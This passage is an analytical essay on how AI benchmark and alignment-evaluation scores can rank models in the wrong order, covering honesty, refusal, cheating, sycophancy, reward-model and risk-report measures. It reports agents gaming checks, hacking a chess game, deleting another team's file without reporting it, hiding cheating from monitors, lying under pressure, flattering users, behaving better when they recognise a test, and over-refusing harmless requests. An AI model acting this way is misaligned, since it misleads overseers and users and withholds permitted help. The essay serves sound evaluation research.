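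These are the most damaging votes a search could find, and deleting the same number at random would almost never change the order. The result mainly shows that the two leading models were nearly tied. When the researchers required the new order to hold beyond the margin of error, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. The small numbers are more worrying as a sign of how few votes it could take to manipulate a close race.

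### The winner's curse

Luck affects the top scores just as often on benchmarks with fixed tasks. The model with the highest score is likely to be both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its ability. Economists call this the winner's curse. It happens even if every developer submits only one model.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the winner's score is overstated on 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of the tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on the full set. They then scaled that excess down to account for the larger size of the full benchmark.

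| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted top score | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

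The adjustment for SWE-bench Verified is only 0.9 points, but 7 of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that. Two systems shared first place in the February 2026 snapshot. In the resampled rankings, each came first about 30% of the time, and the third-place system came first 26% of the time.

Models in the leading group have overlapping plausible ranks, but they are not necessarily equally good. The group also grows as the evaluator becomes more cautious, from 13 models with ranges that cover 80% of the resampled ranks to 29 with ranges that cover 99%. The score adjustment is easier to check. When Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and tested them on the other half, the adjustment reduced the average overstatement of the winners' scores from 2.38 points to 0.73.

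Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks, so SWE-bench Verified would need roughly 2,000 tasks to reduce it to 0.45 points. But if the new tasks had the same share of faulty tests that OpenAI's audit found, adding them would not correct the scoring errors those tests cause.

The way organisers choose tasks can also bias scores, and adding more tasks chosen the same way doesn't remove the bias. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that certain existing models failed. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* that this puts those models at a disadvantage against any new model. In their extreme example, two models each solve half of all possible tasks, but the test contains only tasks that the first solves and the second fails. The first then scores 100% and the second zero, however many tasks the test contains.

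## Which alignment evaluations are exposed

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers and users want, including how honest and safe it is. Developers and outside testers both run them. Companies use the results to decide which models to release and how to train the next ones, so giving a better model a worse score can do more damage here than on a leaderboard of general ability.

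Most of these scores depend on both a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and its capabilities (what it can do). Testers usually want to measure propensities, but a change in capability can also move the score, sometimes in the wrong direction.

### Honesty

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other language tests. The researchers had expected larger models to be less truthful if models learn false answers from human writing.

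This is a reversal only if "better" means larger or more capable. The larger models were worse for a user who wanted true answers to these questions, so the score was right. Even larger models have since reversed the trend by scoring higher, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark*. Neither trend is much evidence about honesty, because a model that repeats a misconception it has absorbed is mistaken rather than lying, and a model that knows the truth can still lie.

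Ren and colleagues built their benchmark to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable statement, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, at least three times, to find out what the model believes. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent belief. Accuracy is a separate score for whether the belief is true.

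Leading models of early 2025 lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A test that mixed accuracy and honesty would have made the larger models look more honest.

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies. Evasive answers and cases where the model lacks a consistent belief don't count as lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27%, so it was neither honest nor lying in at least another 27%. Ren and colleagues report these cases separately, which lets readers tell an evasive model from an honest one.

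Learning more facts can also worsen the score. Suppose a model lies on 40% of the questions it has a belief about. If it has beliefs about 60% of the questions, it lies on 24% of the whole test. If further training gives it beliefs about 90%, it lies on 36% of the test, although it still lies on 40% of the questions it has a belief about. This is an inference from the formula, but it could explain part of the negative correlation with computing power, since larger models probably have consistent beliefs about more of the questions. Dividing the number of lies by the number of questions the model has a belief about would remove the effect.

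### Refusals and harmful answers

A model that refuses everything gets the best score on a test that measures only how often models refuse harmful requests. Testers therefore pair that test with one made of harmless requests, some of which may look dangerous, and count how many the model refuses.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 4 |
| B | 98 | 40 |
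| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 |

The first column alone ranks A last. If one request in 1,000 is harmful in actual use, replacing A with B stops 0.03 more harmful requests per 1,000 but also refuses about 360 more harmless ones. That is about 12,000 extra harmless requests refused for each extra harmful one stopped. This tradeoff would be absurd if the harmful requests were for insults, but might be worth it if they were for help with a biological weapon. As with Finley's tornado warnings, the right balance depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes, which neither column measures.

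The choice of weights doesn't matter if one model does better on both tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes Astra as a Pareto improvement, meaning it did better on at least one of the two measures and no worse on the other.

A different kind of test scores the harmful answers themselves. The score might be the chance that the model complies, multiplied by how useful the answer would be to someone who meant harm. If a weak model complies 60% of the time and its answers rate 0.1 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1, it scores 0.06. A strong model that complies 10% of the time with answers rated 0.8 scores 0.08, which is worse, even though it refuses far more often.

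The score accurately measures how much harm each model could do today. It misleads a developer who treats it as a measure of safeguards and assumes they will work equally well on a more capable model. The compliance rate is more informative about safeguards, but a developer who reports only that rate obscures how much harm the model could do, because the rate counts a useless answer the same as a dangerous one.

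The number of attempts can also change the order. The security startup Gray Swan published safety results in December 2026, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in one attempt. For chemical misuse, the figure is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A hypothetical model X might have safeguards that fail at random on 2% of attempts, while a model Y has safeguards that always fail on 4% of requests and never on the rest. X looks twice as safe on one attempt, but someone who makes 50 attempts at the same request succeeds 64% of the time with X and 4% with Y. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, so the concern is practical as well as theoretical, though nothing suggests that repeated attempts would reverse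 the order of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

Refusals can also make a cautious model look more dangerous. Before a release, developers test whether a model could help with dangerous tasks such as making biological weapons, and a model that refuses the questions may be more capable than its score indicates. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes in these tests to get an upper bound on ability, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly and refuses 5% would score 45%, while a slightly less able successor that answers 35% correctly and refuses 30% would score 65%. According to the commentary, some of Astra's largest gains may well have come from this adjustment. Overestimating danger is usually the safer error before a release, but it makes these scores a poor measure of how ability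 changes between models.

### Cheating

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. They sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan measures how often agents do this, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The error ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

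Such a rate may depend on how hard the tasks are for each model. Suppose a model cheats only when it cannot finish honestly. Let s be the chance that it succeeds honestly and k the chance that it cheats when it is stuck. Its cheating rate is

(1 − s)k.

A model that completes 90% of tasks honestly and cheats on half of the rest cheats on 5% of all tasks. A model that completes 40% honestly and cheats on 10% of the rest cheats on 6%. The first model looks slightly more trustworthy, but it is five times as likely to cheat when stuck. On tasks that neither can complete honestly, the first would cheat 50% of the time and the second 10%.

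Agents often cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, while the earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its runs. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four models on a sorting task and found that they often cheated when the task was impossible, even when the instructions forbade it.

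It is less clear whether difficulty affects Gray Swan's ranking. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, and an agent that gets stuck can always stop and say so. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. That is bad behaviour however hard the task was. But the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also among the most capable, so either greater restraint or greater skill could explain the order. Skill may account for some of the gap, but this is an inference. Publishing each model's rate of honest success in the same scenarios would help to settle the question.

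A test made of impossible tasks avoids the problem, because s is zero for every model and the rate equals k. One of OpenAI's tests comes close to this. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model exceeds its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Skill alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop on tasks this hard.

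Scores can also depend on how the rules are worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a chess test that asked Astra to show its own ability. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 runs. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, Astra used the engine in none of 5 runs. If the definition had made no difference, the probability of such a complete split would be 1 in 53,130. The definition may have removed a real ambiguity, or it may have told the model what the test was looking for. Either way, changing the prompt can move a model from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

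The prompt can change how models rank against each other. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also inflated the capability scores. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and some models' pass rates were up to five times the rate at which they solved tasks without cheating. A score based on passes can therefore rank a model that cheats above a more capable one.

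Other agents can change an agent's behaviour too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A low cheating rate when a model is tested alone is therefore weak evidence that it will rarely cheat in a team.

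Finally, testers can count only the cheating they detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to monitor records of agents' actions, and describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Suppose one model cheats in 10% of runs and the monitor catches 90% of those, while another cheats in 15% and the monitor catches half. Their measured rates are 9% and 7.5%, so the model that cheats more gets the lower rate. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warned that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work. If so, testers would miss a larger share of the cheating in the models where it is most harmful.

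### User approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good and the small number of users who tried the update had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

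The sycophantic version of GPT-4o is the clearest case of a reversal in a measure of alignment, because users had liked it and OpenAI itself judged it to be worse. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who hears that a bad plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up and regret the plan a month later. Asking more users the same question would only have given a more precise measure of the wrong thing, as it would with Chatbot Arena voters who prefer a certain style.

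User approval is still useful evidence, since users know best whether a reply answered their question. But OpenAI also needed a measure that flattery would not raise. Sycophancy tests can provide one by checking whether a model gives in when a user is wrong. If a test includes only mistaken users, though, a model can get the best score by never changing its answer, even when a user is right. This weakness is an inference from the test's design. As with needless refusal, the remedy is to include cases where the model should yield.

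### The accuracy of reward models

Human approval also shapes models during training, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher reward.

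*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher, meaning that training with it raises the true quality of the language model's answers more slowly. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, but the speed of improvement also depends on how much the rewards vary across the answers the language model is likely to give.

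A simple case shows why. Let π(y) be the chance that the language model gives answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer and r̄ the average reward. Suppose training adjusts one number for each answer, the logarithm of its relative weight. Increasing that number changes the average reward at the rate

π(y)(r(y) − r̄).

The squares of these rates add up to Σ π(y)²(r(y) − r̄)². Since no probability exceeds 1, this sum is at most Σ π(y)(r(y) − r̄)², which is the variance of the reward. If the likely answers all get nearly the same reward, the variance is close to zero, so each training step has very little effect.

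The table gives an example with three possible answers and two reward models.

| Answer | Chance that the language model gives it | True quality | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.5% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 49.5% | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0 |
| C | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Reward model X ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model Y wrongly prefers C to B, so its accuracy is 67%. But X hardly distinguishes A from B, the two answers that matter at the start of training. Reward variance is 0.010 under X and 0.248 under Y, and true quality initially rises about 46 times as fast with Y. Both models use the full range from 0 to 1, so putting them on a common scale would not remove the difference.

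If the language model usually gave A or C instead of A or B, with a 49.5% chance of each, X would be the better teacher by about 25%. This illustrates another of the paper's results, that different reward models work better for different language models. A ranking of reward models alone therefore can't identify the best teacher for every language model.

Accuracy still matters, because the argument is about the speed of training. A developer with X could train for longer or take larger steps. And a reward model whose scores varied widely but which scored B above A would quickly train the language model to give the worse answer. Testers should report both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores for the language model they intend to train.

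### Scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. It combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into a capabilities score and compared that score with the model's safety results. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capabilities and training compute, though the relation varied by subject.

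| Relation to general capability | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Strong | Alignment, truthfulness, supervision of tasks that are hard for people to check, resistance to fixed sets of misleading inputs |
| Weak | Bias, calibration, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model |
| Negative | Sycophancy, risk of helping to make weapons |

The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains. A developer can raise a model's score on a benchmark in the first row just by making the model more capable. The score still provides some useful information, since a truthful answer is useful whatever produced it. A weak correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also correlate weakly.

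One remedy is to compare each model with others of similar ability. Suppose an older model scores 68% on a safety test and models of similar ability average 60%, while a newer model scores 82% and models of similar ability average 80%. The newer model has the higher raw score, but the older one beats its average by 8 points rather than 2. This margin is more useful for judging which developer's safety work achieved more, though the raw score is more useful to someone choosing a model to use.

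The negative correlation for weapons risk has the opposite effect, making weaker models look safer. This affects whole risk assessments as well as single tests. Three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but removed nothing from it.

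A better-aligned model can pose more risk than its predecessor if it is also more capable. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned and, if it is, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, for a total risk of 0.2%. Its successor has a 5% chance of being misaligned and, if it is, a 20% chance of being capable enough, for a total risk of 1%, five times as high. Both risk assessments are correct, but anyone who took the first model's lower risk as evidence of better alignment would rank the two models' alignment in the wrong order.

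Limited capability is only part of the case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and also makes claims about alignment and monitoring. The report lists as a limitation that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. There are signs that the argument from limited capability is weakening. On the separate question of automated AI research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

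Models that recognise a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Reading several tests together

Developers can reply that they rarely rely on one of these scores alone. They publish long reports with many tests, and people read the results before deciding anything. A model that refused everything would fail the test of needless refusals, and a model that evaded every question would be useless. Faisal notes that Google's newest models, which cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read. METR's review of Anthropic's report also supports the reply, because the reviewers identified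 what a finding of low risk depended on.

This answers much of the worry about refusals, because the second test directly measures what the first leaves out. It is less convincing when several tests share a source of error. If a model can tell when it is being tested, its results on honesty, cheating and harmful requests may all look too good. Ten such results provide less evidence than ten independent ones, as with related seed questions in Cooke's method. Human judgement can also fail to catch the problem. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company released it anyway because the measured results were favourable. During training, an algorithm acts on each reward immediately, without a person first reading the scores together.

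In the table, "inference" marks a reversal that follows from how a score works but that no test above has shown in real models.

| Test | What "better" should mean | Possible reversal | Which models the error favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, read as a test of honesty | Says what it believes | Knowledge passes for honesty | Larger models, though smaller ones in 2021 | Observed trends in scores; accuracy and honesty diverge on MASK |
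| MASK | Less ready to lie | Evasion counts as not lying, and new beliefs create new chances to lie | Evasive or ignorant models | Follows from the formula; effect on the ranking is inference |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones | Refusing everything scores best | Overcautious models | Follows from the formula |
| Usefulness of harmful answers | Stronger safeguards | Incompetence passes for caution | Weak models | Inference, consistent with the negative correlation in *Safetywashing* |
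| Dangerous-capability tests that count refusals as successes | Less able to do harm | Caution passes for dangerous ability | Models that refuse less | Follows from the formula; its effect on Astra's scores is a commentator's suspicion |
| Cheating rate | Less ready to cheat | A skilled model seldom gets stuck, or hides its cheating | More capable models | Cheating on impossible tasks observed; effect on Gray Swan's ranking is inference |
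| User approval | Serves users well over time | Flattery wins approval | Sycophantic models | Observed in GPT-4o, 2025 |
| Accuracy of a reward model | Teaches a language model faster | Correctly ordered rewards that barely differ | Accurate reward models with low variance | Proved |
| Overall finding of low risk, read as a finding of good alignment | Better aligned | Limited ability passes for good alignment | Weak models | METR's judgement of what the finding rests on; a reversal between two models is inference |
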